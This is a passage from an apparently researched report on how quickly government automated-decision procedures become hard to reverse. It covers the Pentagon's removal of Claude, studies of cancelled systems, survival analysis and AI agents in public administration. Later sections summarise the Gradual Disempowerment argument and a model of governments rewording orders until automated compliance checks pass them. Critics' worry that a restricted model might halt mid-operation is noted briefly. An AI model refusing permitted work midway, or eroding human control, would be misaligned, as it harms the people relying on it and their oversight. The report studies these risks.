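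- In early June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026)).
- On 10 September, just after the deadline, the official in charge of the dispute, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the work had moved. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that he expected to finish by the end of the month.
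- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic by two votes to one, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Unlike the civilian agencies, the Pentagon therefore had no reason to move back.
- In early October the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

The whole process took a little over seven months, about a month past the deadline but almost five months less than Saunders's lower estimate. His estimate was for certifying a replacement system in general, and he had no particular reason to assume that the defense secretary would be pushing it through. Contractors and users who prefer a product also have reasons to exaggerate how hard it is to leave. Still, after using Claude on these networks for less than two years, the Pentagon needed more than half a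 year to remove it, despite a presidential order, a large budget and several rivals willing to replace it.

### When did Maven stop using it?

People close to the work disagree about how quickly the military stopped using Claude. Michael said on 10 September that everything in Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago". But *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, cites the BBC's sources as saying that the military was still using Claude in early October to sort satellite images and drone footage and to help identify possible targets, including in operations against Iran.

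This sounds like Maven's work, but the report refers only to the military's main intelligence and data systems. If the sources meant some other system, it might have been part of the 10% that Michael said was left. Or Palantir may already have changed the model in Maven while some units reached Claude another way. If the sources meant Maven itself, either they or Michael were wrong.

Neither side's account is easy to check. The sources were anonymous, and Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and spoke while the department was fighting the company in court. He also didn't say whether he meant 90% of users, contracts, computing work or something else, and these could be very different amounts. The last tenth may well have been the hardest, since a department in a hurry would normally move the simple systems first.

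It is similarly hard to judge how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. In March an IT contractor had told Air Force Times that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers. Both could be true, because the models changed considerably between March and September. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the switch had not disrupted operations, but Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, points out that he was speaking as a military contractor whose platform had included Claude. Nobody seems to have published a test of the old and new systems on the same tasks.

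Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the department's dispute with its maker, because any company's model might fall behind. Anthropic's critics worried that a model with too many restrictions might shut down in the middle of an operation, a possibility the appeals court accepted. Using several suppliers reduces both risks, but only if the department keeps more than one of them connected and approved.

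### How much does this say about decisions on people?

Removing Claude took far less time than the IRS has spent on its Master File. But apart from a few people with spreadsheets, the Pentagon gave the same work to other models rather than to human analysts, so the quick removal doesn't show that systems built on language models are simple to undo. An agency could become very good at changing models and still have no fallback if it wanted to stop using them altogether.

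Most of the work also differed from the decisions in the earlier cases. Kahn said in March that the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that Claude was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. The known civilian uses were mainly coding, drafting and summarising. None of these agencies appears to have used Claude to decide who got a benefit or a visa.

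An agency that did so would have another problem when it changed supplier, because the new model would decide some cases differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a benefits agency handles a million claims a year and two models agree on 97% of them. Changing the model would then give 30,000 people a year a different result under the same law. Some of the new decisions would be better and some worse, and the agency would have to find out which before it switched, or explain to a court why identical claimants had received different answers. The mortgage companies faced a milder version of this problem when a score of 700 on one model did not mean the same as 700 on another.

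Military analysts can more easily tolerate a new model that produces different outputs, at least legally, because nobody has a right to the same summary of a drone video as last month. A wrong summary could do far more harm than a wrong benefit payment, which is a reason to test the new model carefully, but it doesn't create a backlog of past decisions for someone to compare.

The case is fairly good evidence that a determined government can move people and software from one model to another in months. It is much weaker evidence about how hard it is to move a procedure that has to treat a million people consistently.

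### A dollar per agency

Price was one reason agencies had adopted these tools so quickly. In August 2025 the GSA announced that any federal agency could buy OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for US$1 through the OneGov purchasing programme (GSA (2025)). Anthropic also offered Claude for US$1 per agency, and xAI then offered Grok for 42 cents (GSA (2025)).

A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the federal price for ChatGPT Enterprise had been US$191 per user per year (*GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*). An agency with 5,000 users would have paid US$955,000 a year at that price, but paid US$1 under the partnership.

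This looks like the low opening price that Farrell and Klemperer's model predicts when a buyer will later find it costly to leave. There are more innocent explanations, though they are also consistent with charging more later. A company might give its product away to let people find out whether it is useful, or because a large government customer impresses other buyers. According to FedScoop, OpenAI said the programme had helped agencies understand the tools and plan for continued use.

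The offers for ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini were due to expire on 30 September 2026. Under Google's terms, customers would then have to renew at a per-user price. Under OpenAI's terms, subscriptions would not renew automatically, so an agency that did nothing would not be charged for a renewal.

OpenAI then agreed to a new deal under which agencies pay for what they use, with no access fee or minimum order. They get 50% off the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and generate (GSA). When the GSA announced the deal, it had not yet said what would happen to the Gemini and Claude offers, according to FedScoop.

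The price of ChatGPT has therefore risen from almost nothing, by an amount that depends on how much each agency uses it. With the discount, spending reaches the old US$191 per user only if each person uses an average of US$382 worth of tokens a year at full price. An agency with 5,000 staff who each use US$200 worth would pay US$100 per person, or US$500,000 in total. That is half a million times the introductory price and about half the price before that. Staff who open the chatbot once a month would cost very little. A program that reads every page of every benefit claim could cost a lot, and its bill would rise with the number of claims.

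The GSA says that OneGov has saved nearly US$1.7 billion, including US$1.4 billion from AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees. The AI savings come to US$400 per employee, which covers several products but is more than twice the old price of a ChatGPT subscription. Many agencies would never have bought subscriptions for everybody at full price. If the GSA counted subscriptions they wouldn't have bought as savings, its figure overstates how much the government would otherwise have spent.

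How much a supplier can charge after the introductory period depends on how much it would cost the agency to leave. The Treasury's engineers changed tools in days, so a company that tried to double its price for coding help would probably lose them. Maven's developers needed months to rebuild their workflows, so a threat to leave would have been less convincing. After a US$1 introductory year, an agency whose staff used a model to draft emails is in a strong position to bargain, but one that built its case-handling around a single model may find it expensive to replace.

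## How fast does reversal become hard, across all the cases?

The Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude, while the IRS has been trying to replace its Master File since 1968. Single cases vary too much to show how quickly automated procedures usually become hard to reverse. Three studies have compared groups of cases, but none measured this speed directly.

### Sixty-one systems that ended

Redden and colleagues spent most of 2020 compiling their list of 61 paused, cancelled or banned systems by asking experts in several countries and searching news reports and official documents. Only 31 of the systems had been in full use. Nine ended after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums, many imposed by American cities on facial recognition, and may have come before anyone in those places used the technology.

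Of the 31 systems in use, 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. Critical press coverage played a part in 17, so at least four systems faced both. These figures probably exaggerate the role of outsiders, because a cancellation that follows a lawsuit or a scandal is easier to find than a quiet one.

Even so, some programs seem to have ended through ordinary management decisions. Kent Police in England dropped a crime-prediction program after five years because they couldn't show that it reduced crime and didn't want to keep paying for the licence. After about six years, Bristol's council gave up a tool that scored benefit claims for risk, because the tool hadn't saved staff the work they expected it to.

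A table of the study's detailed cases gives start and end years for nine systems that were in use, but the study doesn't include average lifetimes.

| System | Listed years | Length | Check against other dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois child-abuse risk scores | 2015–2017 | 2 | Ended in December 2017 |
| MiDAS fraud findings | 2013–2015 | 2 | 23 months |
| Robodebt | 2016–2019 | 3 | Began in mid-2015, so over 4 |
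| Burglary prediction in Baden-Württemberg, Germany | 2015–2019 | 4 | A trial throughout |
| Durham police reoffending scores | 2016–2020 | 4 | Mid-2016 to September 2020 |
| SyRI | 2014–2020 | 6 | In use from 2008, before its statute, so perhaps 12 |
| English councils' benefit risk scores | 2013–2020 | 7 | Combines several councils |
| Los Angeles police, LASER | 2011–2018 | 7 | Ended in August 2018 |
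| Los Angeles police, PredPol | 2009–2020 | 11 | Ended in April 2020 |

The median of the listed lengths is 4 years. It rises to 5 with Robodebt corrected to 4 years, SyRI corrected to 12, Bristol's 6 years used for the councils, and the German trial left out. Counting each of the four councils with usable dates separately brings it back to 4.

Eight more systems on the longer list have usable dates. They are Indiana's welfare system, a Michigan program that matched food-aid recipients with arrest warrants, Denmark's EFI, the British visa tool, Poland's profiling of unemployed people, crime prediction in Kent and Santa Cruz, and Houston's scoring of teachers. Adding them to the eight corrected entries gives 16 systems with a median of 5 years. Four or five years is therefore a fairly stable figure for systems that ended, but it doesn't cover systems that are still running.

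### Forty campaigns

Johnson and colleagues did include algorithms that survived. They studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had succeeded by early 2024. They used news reports and court papers to put the events in each campaign in order, then looked for differences between campaigns that ended quickly and those that ended slowly.

The speeds varied widely. An American charity for people with eating disorders shut down its chatbot two days after a user posted screenshots of its harmful advice. Oregon stopped using a tool that screened reports of child neglect two weeks after a critical news story, though it had been working on the tool for four years. An algorithm that decides which poor families in Jordan get cash was still running nearly five years after its launch.

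Stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms that other parts of an organisation depended on. Reversals that a court or regulator imposed were the slowest. None was quick, and they often took several years. They were also expensive. The lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent about 2,000 hours on their case and more than US$40,000 on experts.

Court cases may take longer because people usually sue after an agency has refused to stop, so the cases involve the most stubborn agencies, and not necessarily because courts are slow. Michigan took only about four months to end its automated fraud findings after claimants sued. Johnson and colleagues found that passing a new ban takes far less time than arguing over existing law. But the American city bans followed years of campaigning, according to Redden and colleagues, so this comparison depends on whether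 those years are counted.

The 40 cases are a poor sample of government software. The researchers chose them for variety and good documentation, and one of the cases is a feature that hides the background on video calls. The researchers also counted a product as abandoned even if only one customer had dropped it. They therefore counted PredPol as abandoned, although dozens of American police departments had used it and its maker kept selling it under a new name.

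### The institutional ratchet

Dedyaev proposes an explanation, missing from both of these studies, for why officials find it easier to start a harsh procedure than to end one. This explanation, the institutional ratchet, builds on Pierson's work on increasing returns. A welfare system can both help claimants and police them. Within a single budget year, an agency can count the fraud it has found and the money it has saved, but can't easily count the crises it has prevented. Ordinary budget politics therefore pushes the system towards policing, and reversing that shift takes a court, a legislature or a scandal.

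Dedyaev tested this on six American welfare systems. He scored each system at two or three dates on six features, such as how well appeals worked and who bore the burden of its mistakes. He used 52 documents to assign 84 scores across 14 time points.

Three of the six systems moved towards control. New York's labour department, for example, turned an emergency fraud check from 2020 into a permanent system. The department said it had prevented more than US$36 billion of fraud, but couldn't document the figure when state auditors asked. In Illinois, a statute helped entrench a system that assigns Medicaid recipients to health plans. If a recipient doesn't choose a plan within 90 days, the system's choice stands.

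The other three cases did not follow this pattern. Los Angeles County's homelessness programme and a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hardly changed on the six features. In Washington State, legislators twice passed ordinary laws to strengthen a programme for young people leaving foster care. Dedyaev concludes that the ratchet works only under certain conditions, chiefly when a system can punish claimants with little human input beforehand.

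The evidence for the ratchet has several weaknesses:

- One person did all the scoring. The article promises a full codebook, which would let others repeat the work, but nobody has tested whether they would reach the same scores.
- Dedyaev picked each case to show a particular part of the mechanism, so three out of six is not an estimate of how often systems drift.
- The cost of reversal comes from MiDAS alone. The nine years and US$20 million mostly measure the fight over compensation. They are also hard to compare with the single decision that started the system, since that leaves out what Michigan spent on building it.
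- The article rejects crises as the main cause of drift partly because MiDAS and New York's system both arose from the pandemic but developed differently. MiDAS began in 2013.

England also has possible counterexamples. North Tyneside's council stopped scoring benefit claims in 2019 because the software often flagged low-risk claims as high-risk, which delayed payments. Redden and colleagues mention no court order or new law. Dedyaev had said in advance that a routine reversal like this would count against the ratchet if it cost about as much as the original change. But nobody seems to have recorded what the reversal cost North Tyneside, and the theory is about American states.

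The ratchet is a plausible reason for officials to put off deciding to stop. There is much less evidence that stopping itself becomes expensive.

### The four delays side by side

The next table lists the procedures with usable dates, ordered by how long they ran before a minister, agency or court decided to stop them. The figures are in years, and most are approximate. A zero under detection means the first warning came before launch.

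| Procedure | Detection | Decision | Launch to decision | Shutdown | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English exam grades | 0 | 0.1 | Days | Days | Weeks |
| MiDAS fraud findings | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 | Short | 8.4 |
| Danish debt collection | Not dated | Not dated | 2 | Short | Over 5 |
| Arkansas care hours | Under 1 | 2 | 2.4 | Up to 0.6 | Mostly never |
| Robodebt | 0 | 5 | 4.4 | Days | 1 for most refunds; 8.7 for compensation, if the last payments in 2028 are on time |
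| South African grant | Under 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.7 | Awaiting appeal in mid-2025 | Not begun by mid-2025 |
| Dutch savings tax | Not dated | Not dated | 5 | 6, if on time | Under way |
| Idaho care budgets | Under 1 | 4 | 5 | Over 4, with cuts on hold | Mostly avoided |
| SyRI | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Days | Little needed |
| British visa tool | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 | Days | None ordered |
| Dutch childcare risk model | 4 | 3 | 7 | Short | Over 5 |
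| Swedish risk score | 5 | 7 | 12 | Short | Unclear |

Johnson and colleagues report that three people in Arkansas shared a US$460,000 settlement, while hundreds of others who had lost care in the same way got nothing.

For the ten procedures with dates for both detection and decision, the median detection time is under a year and the median decision time is 3.5 years. These medians don't change if the Dutch risk model is counted as taking seven years to detect and almost no time to stop. Detection can take much longer, as it did with Centrelink, which apportioned people's income for almost thirty years before senators questioned the method.

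Across all twelve procedures, the median time from launch to the decision to stop is just under five years. This is close to the figure from the 2022 study, but it isn't independent support, because half of the twelve are also on that study's list.

Eight of the twelve procedures shut down quickly, and age made little difference. Sweden dropped its risk score without much trouble after twelve years, whereas Arkansas needed months to change its method after less than two and a half years. The four procedures that were slow to shut down all set what each person received or owed. England's exam grading did too, but it shut down quickly because a fallback was ready.

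The table leaves out replacements because they would distort the medians. Indiana ended IBM's contract within about two months of deciding to, while the American mortgage industry took eight years after a statute passed to make a new credit score generally available.

### Why the systems that ended mislead

A list of cancelled systems leaves out every system that is still running. Sweden's risk score was seven years old and still in use when Redden and colleagues finished collecting cases in September 2020, so it could not appear on their list. It lasted twelve years in all. A system launched in 2015 could only make the list if it ended within about five years. The median lifespan of the listed systems therefore understates how long systems last, most of all for recent launches.

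In the New South Wales survey, 89 systems were in use and only one ended in three years, a rate of about 0.4% a year, or somewhat more if many of the systems were new. At that rate, 96% of systems would still be running after ten years. The true rate is probably higher, because the survey has gaps, but it still seems unlikely that a typical system lasts only four or five years.

The cases also leave out systems that were dropped without public controversy, which skews the evidence in a different way. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, reviewed research and journalism on why organisations abandon AI systems, and collected cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners. They found that organisations often had reasons unrelated to ethics, such as high maintenance costs or the loss of staff who understood the system. They point out that Johnson and colleagues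 mainly studied systems that people had criticised as harmful after launch.

An agency that lets a contract lapse has little reason to announce it. Los Angeles police suspended LASER in August 2018, but the public didn't find out until the following spring. Redden and colleagues learned about two of the English councils only from anonymous interviews. Many of the unrecorded endings were probably easy, so the published cases may make stopping look rarer and harder than it is.

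### Counting the systems that are still running

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial finishes before all the patients have died. They can't wait for the last death, but leaving out the living would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Survival analysis solves this by including each patient's data for as long as the researchers observed them.

The same method works for software. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country launched ten automated procedures at different times. Five have ended, after 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 years. The other five are still running after 3, 5, 5, 9 and 10 years. The five that ended lasted a median of 4 years.

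To include the rest, we can take each year in which a procedure ended and calculate what share of the procedures observed up to that point survived that year. We then multiply these shares together.

| Year | Observed up to this point | Ended | Share that survived | Share surviving since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 69% |
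| 6 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 51% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 34% |

The number of procedures observed drops from nine to seven between years 3 and 4 because one ended and another is only 3 years old. The 3-year-old procedure counts as surviving for those three years and then leaves the calculation, since its later outcome is unknown.

The share of procedures still running first falls below half in year 8, so the estimated median lifetime is 8 years, twice the median for the ended procedures alone. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only ten procedures.

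Researchers could apply the method to the 40 cases that Johnson and colleagues collected, because 16 of those algorithms were still in use. But the result would describe only algorithms that attracted a campaign. An estimate for automated procedures in general needs a list that includes every procedure from its launch, whether or not anyone later complained about it. No such list seems to exist for any large government.

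Survival analysis also assumes that the procedures still running at a given age will end at about the same rate as others of that age. This assumption could fail if, for example, most recent launches are machine-learned models and most older ones are coded rules. To study reversal, it would be better to measure time from the first warning than from launch, because nobody has a reason to end a procedure that works well.

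### A long life doesn't prove a high cost

Even a perfect survival curve would show only how long procedures last. The window model depends on how quickly they become hard to reverse, and a procedure can last for years while remaining easy to reverse. Sweden's risk score lasted twelve years mainly because the agency rejected criticism of it. Denmark's debt-collection system lasted two years, but by then stopping it was already very expensive.

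Measuring the growth directly would require estimating the cost of stopping the same procedure at two or more dates. None of the three comparative studies does this. Most individual cases have at most one figure, such as the US$49.5 million that Indiana owed IBM when it took the work back.

Refunds are a partial exception, because they build up with each case. The government unlawfully collected about A$751 million through Robodebt in a little under four and a half years, so the refunds it would owe grew by an average of about A$170 million a year. The growth was uneven, since the department sent far more letters after late 2016.

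Other obstacles to reversal grow in sudden jumps, which an average would hide. This probably happened with Dutch student grants in 1986 and with Dutch speeding fines at launch.

### A cautious estimate

There is little direct evidence, so any figure for the reversibility window is partly guesswork. The ranges below are this reference's own estimates, based on a few cases and some arithmetic. They apply to ending a procedure, not to changing its supplier.

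| Type of procedure | When reversal probably becomes hard | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| One-off decisions with a deadline | Weeks | English exam grades |
| Checks that choose whom to investigate | No clear limit in the first 10 years | Swedish and Dutch risk scores, SyRI |
| Procedures that set payments or care, where caseworkers stay on | 3 to 7 years | Arkansas, staff turnover, skill loss at AccComp |
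| Procedures that replace staff or rewrite the law from the start | At launch, or within 2 years | Danish debt collection, Dutch speeding fines |
| Central records that many other systems use | 5 to 20 years | Dutch student grants, IRS Master File |

The estimate for investigative checks is the best supported, because several governments dropped such checks after five years or more with little disruption. It would overstate how long reversal stays easy for a check that also takes money from people, as Robodebt did, because the refunds owed keep growing even if the software is easy to switch off.

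The evidence for the range of three to seven years is weaker. The range assumes that about a tenth of the trained caseworkers leave each year, so about half are gone after seven. Arkansas could still change its method in the third year, though this was closer to replacement than reversal. The accountants at AccComp needed about two years to start recovering their skills, even with outside help.

The range for central records is the most uncertain. Its lower end is the time it might have taken other offices to stop keeping their own copies, and its upper end is the roughly twenty years the Dutch grants agency took to give up individual judgment. The IRS first tried to replace the Master File within a decade of creating it, but the attempt failed partly for reasons unrelated to the file's age, including privacy.

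A procedure can also move from one row to another. An agency that automates its benefit decisions may have several years to reverse the change if it keeps its caseworkers. With the same software, an agency that dismisses them in the first month is in much the same position as Denmark's tax agency.

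## Will more capable AI shorten or lengthen the time in which reversal is feasible?

Most of the procedures behind those estimates used coded rules or risk scores. Agencies can now buy AI that reads a whole case file, writes the letter and carries out the next step. This could change how quickly they lose their caseworkers and how quickly anyone finds a fault. But as of late 2026, such systems seem to make fairly few public decisions. Agencies mostly use AI to draft text, summarise documents or pick out cases for a person to look at.

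### What American agencies report

US federal agencies publish yearly lists of their uses of AI, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the office that oversees agencies for the president, combines. The 2025 total was 3,611, a 105% increase from 2024, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the increase at nearly 70%. The percentages differ because Global Government Forum counts 1,757 uses in 2024, while FedScoop's percentage is consistent with the count of about 2,133 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*.

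Some of the growth comes only from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects. Without NASA, and with the higher figure for 2024, the total grew by about 51%.

Agencies must label an AI use "high-impact" if its output is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects. Only 445 uses, or 12%, had this label, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Among all uses for which agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60% were in a pilot or an earlier stage. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, listed just 17 uses that help to deliver services or process benefits.

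These figures probably understate how much AI affects decisions. Agencies classified 110 uses as not high-impact even though the rules presume that they are, often because the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, told FedScoop that this definition was extremely narrow. The British Home Office could have used it to exclude its visa tool, since an official always made the final decision.

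OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also doesn't require agencies to list ordinary commercial products individually unless a use is high-impact. In 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. If an official asks a chatbot to summarise a disability claim and then decides the claim from the summary, that use may not appear on the agency's list.

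Agencies had until April 2026 to bring certain high-impact uses of AI into line with minimum rules on risk or end those uses. Several edited their lists of uses around that time, and some removed the high-impact label from a use. Removing a label is much easier than removing a system, so the deadline is a poor test of how easily agencies could stop using their systems.

American agencies had retired about 9% of the listed uses, or roughly 325. New South Wales seemed to retire automated systems much less often, but many of the retired American ones may have been trials, or tools that were replaced by newer ones.

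### Choosing whom to check

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. In November 2026 it was testing an AI model that chooses which claims to review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that a month earlier the department had told an MP that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". Both statements could be true, because a review checks whether a claim is accurate and need not lead to a fraud investigation, though the claimant still has to go through it.

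Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes the department's own assessment of an earlier anti-fraud model, which found that the model was more likely to refer people aged 35 and over, but that those referrals were less likely to be correct. The department concluded that the model wasn't working as well as it had expected.

The new model should be fairly easy to stop, as the Swedish and Dutch risk scores were. The DWP is also investing in up to 3,000 more counter-fraud staff, so it isn't losing the people who could check claims without the model. The budget may be a bigger obstacle. The department has promised gross savings of £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31 from all its work on fraud, error and debt. If forecasters attribute part of those savings to the model, stopping it would leave a gap in the forecasts, as stopping Robodebt did.

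American states have a more direct financial reason to automate. Under a 2025 law, most states that too often pay the wrong amount of food assistance, known as SNAP, will have to cover 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of the benefits. For a state that distributes US$1 billion a year, that is US$50 million to US$150 million. States generally start to pay at an error rate of 6%, and the national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 financial year. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that flags possible mistakes in SNAP cases.

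Other states are using AI earlier in the process. New Hampshire is working to simplify how people submit information for unemployment claims with Google's Gemini, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Florida's lawmakers included an AI system for checking SNAP eligibility in their 2027 budget but refused nearly US$50 million for upgrades to the state's ageing eligibility system, Garcia reports in *Florida may hire an AI vendor*. If the new software depends on the old system's records, Florida will have to untangle two systems instead of one.

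Forty-four state Medicaid programmes face the added pressure of a January 2027 deadline for re-examining millions of people's eligibility, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout*. A state that buys a predictive tool for this must choose whether to risk removing people who qualify or keeping people who don't.

### Half a government in two years

The United Arab Emirates plans to go much further and move half of its government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". Its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced the plan in April 2026. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* adds that the government will assess ministers partly on how fast they make this change.

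The cabinet later chose the first services to move, in four broad categories covering citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, according to the Dubai Media Office. On 25 November it approved a detailed strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, which 17 technology partners have joined. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists targets that include cutting the time government operations take by at least half, training 80,000 federal employees in AI, and improving the "quality and accuracy" of government work by 90%.

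The last target is unclear, because an office that already gets 95% of decisions right could cut its errors by 90% but could not become 90% more accurate. The plan also isn't evidence that agents are already deciding many cases, because its deadline is in spring 2028 and a service might count as transformed if an agent only fills in forms.

Still, several parts of the plan resemble features that made earlier procedures hard to reverse. The government intends to redesign its policies and processes around AI, as Dutch lawmakers did with student grants. It has also approved a policy of collecting data once and sharing it between agencies. The training might help keep experienced people in their jobs, but someone who learns to supervise an agent may still forget how to decide a case.

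### Fewer people, more cases

Staff cuts are one reason to expect a shorter window for reversal. An IT official at the US Agriculture Department said that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). This is only one official's remark, but a smaller staff can generally review fewer cases.

Peterson (2026) points out in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that an agency can't send human reviewers more cases than they have time for. Suppose an agency handles a million cases a year and its software marks 200,000 of them as uncertain. If the staff can review only 100,000, the agency can hire more people, use the software for half as many cases, or send reviewers only the 100,000 most uncertain cases. The last choice costs nothing, but the software then decides the other 100,000 uncertain cases each year,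 and the agency has less reason to keep people who could have decided them.

One agent may also do work that used to need a dozen separate programs. For example, an agency might use one agent to run twelve procedures that would each need 50 caseworkers to do by hand, and keep 100 people who could work on any of them. It could easily switch off two procedures. But a fault in the underlying model might affect all twelve, and the agency would then need 600 people to replace the agent. It would probably keep running the agent despite knowing it was faulty.

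A fault in one model can repeat across a very large number of cases. Al Bayan's *أكسيوس* (2026), an Arabic summary of the Axios article, reports policy analysts' warning that a slight difference in reported income between two applications could automatically exclude someone who qualifies. Software could make that mistake in every similar case, while a tired caseworker might make it a few times.

A consistent mistake is easier to correct. Once Australia accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could look for all the debts that relied on it. A language model's mistakes may be harder to correct, because two similar files can get different answers for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Brookings points out that an official can trace an odd result from an ordinary database query step by step, but may not be able to explain or reproduce an AI system's recommendation. The people who built the system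 may also work outside the agency. Contractors had helped develop 72% of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which agencies gave this information.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the much broader argument that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. A state depends on people to pay taxes, fight its wars and run its offices, and officials who are asked to do something cruel or illegal can refuse. If AI does more of this work, the state depends less on people, and their wishes may count for less even if elections continue.

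This could happen without any AI rebelling. Each agency could have a good reason to automate its next task, and one that held back would look slow and expensive. The effects might also reinforce each other. For example, companies that need fewer workers could gain influence over law and use it to remove obstacles to further automation. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose their influence permanently without ever deciding to give it up.

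In the window model, this would make reversal harder as human alternatives disappeared, and would make governments slower to decide. The people harmed would still want reversal but would have less power to force it.

The history of automated decisions supports the early steps of this argument better than its conclusion. Dutch grant officers lost their discretion gradually, and AccComp's accountants lost their skills without anyone planning it. But welfare claimants have never had much power over the state through their work. They stopped Robodebt and Michigan's fraud findings mainly through courts, and journalists helped to expose other systems. Automating benefit decisions doesn't by itself weaken the courts or the press. The larger argument depends on AI also taking over much of the work of courts and journalists, and we can't tell from benefits scandals whether that will happen.

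### When the next government inherits the system

Peterson considers a different danger, that a good government might build a system useful to a bad successor. Courts and auditors need AI-assisted decisions to be predictable and well documented. An agency therefore turns vague legal duties into fixed tests, and software checks each proposed action against them. Peterson uses the term "alignment surface" for the line between actions that pass and actions that fail.

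Fixed tests make open lawbreaking easier to catch. But a new government can draft an order, see whether the tests flag it, and reword it until a harmful version passes. In an ordinary bureaucracy, it would need many officials to cooperate, and some might refuse or talk to a newspaper.

Peterson's basic formula for the chance that an autocratic government succeeds in this way is

p = 1 − e^−(a + k·x·s)

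The variable x is the share of official work that goes through the system, and s is how standardised its tests are, from 0 to 1. The term a covers ways of abusing power without the system, and k is larger when safeguards are weak. Because x and s are multiplied, standard tests do little harm in a small system and much more in one that covers the whole government.

The table uses made-up values, with a = 0.1, k = 0.5 and x = 1. The chance of successful open abuse is also made up. It falls quickly at first and then slowly, as Peterson assumes.

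| Standardisation (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes the tests succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 30% | 44% |
| 1 | 15% | 45% | 53% |

Some standardisation makes the country safer, but beyond a certain point more of it adds risk.

Peterson then considers a crisis that pushes a government into automating too much. A later democratic government would keep the record-keeping that deters open abuse and try to make the tests less reusable, stopping once further changes no longer seemed worthwhile. If it reduced s from 1 to 0.8 while open abuse stayed at 15%, the total risk would fall from 53% to 48%, still above the 44% at the halfway point. Peterson therefore expects such a government to undo only part of the expansion.

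This is a theory, and there is no data on how large k is or whether the effect exists. Peterson accepts that precise tests might also leave a successor fewer grey areas to exploit. The danger is smaller where AI only advises, which is how most agencies seem to use it so far.

A new government may also have simpler methods. In 2017 ICE removed the release option from its detention software without having to learn how to get past a review. More recently, according to FedScoop, one agency in the US health department has reported using AI to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. This shows a new administration using AI for work that would otherwise have taken many officials, though it isn't evidence of abuse, because agencies are supposed to follow such orders.

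The main obstacle to reversal is that a government which benefits from a harmful procedure has no reason to stop it. Even if someone finds the fault quickly, the decision to stop the procedure may have to wait for an election.

### What AI could make easier

General-purpose models are easier to replace than most older software. The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude, and some civilian teams changed models in days. A shared platform like FedAI could make switching between its partners' models easier still, but every agency might then depend on the platform. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) says that the British public sector relies on a few large suppliers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and that the government seems too comfortable with this.

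AI can also help rewrite old code. The IRS has used it while converting parts of the Master File, though it hasn't published how much time this saved. A 2026 issue of *Policy & Practice*, the American Public Human Services Association's magazine for welfare officials, includes one article on using AI-assisted programming to replace eligibility systems piece by piece and another on building an "intelligence layer" around existing systems. Replacing old code could make reversal easier, but a new layer would probably add connections that someone has to undo later.

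Faster programming can shorten only part of the time a reversal takes. Software probably accounted for about two of the six years the Netherlands needed to start taxing actual returns on savings. If AI had halved that work, the change would still have taken about five years, because parliament had to agree on the rules.

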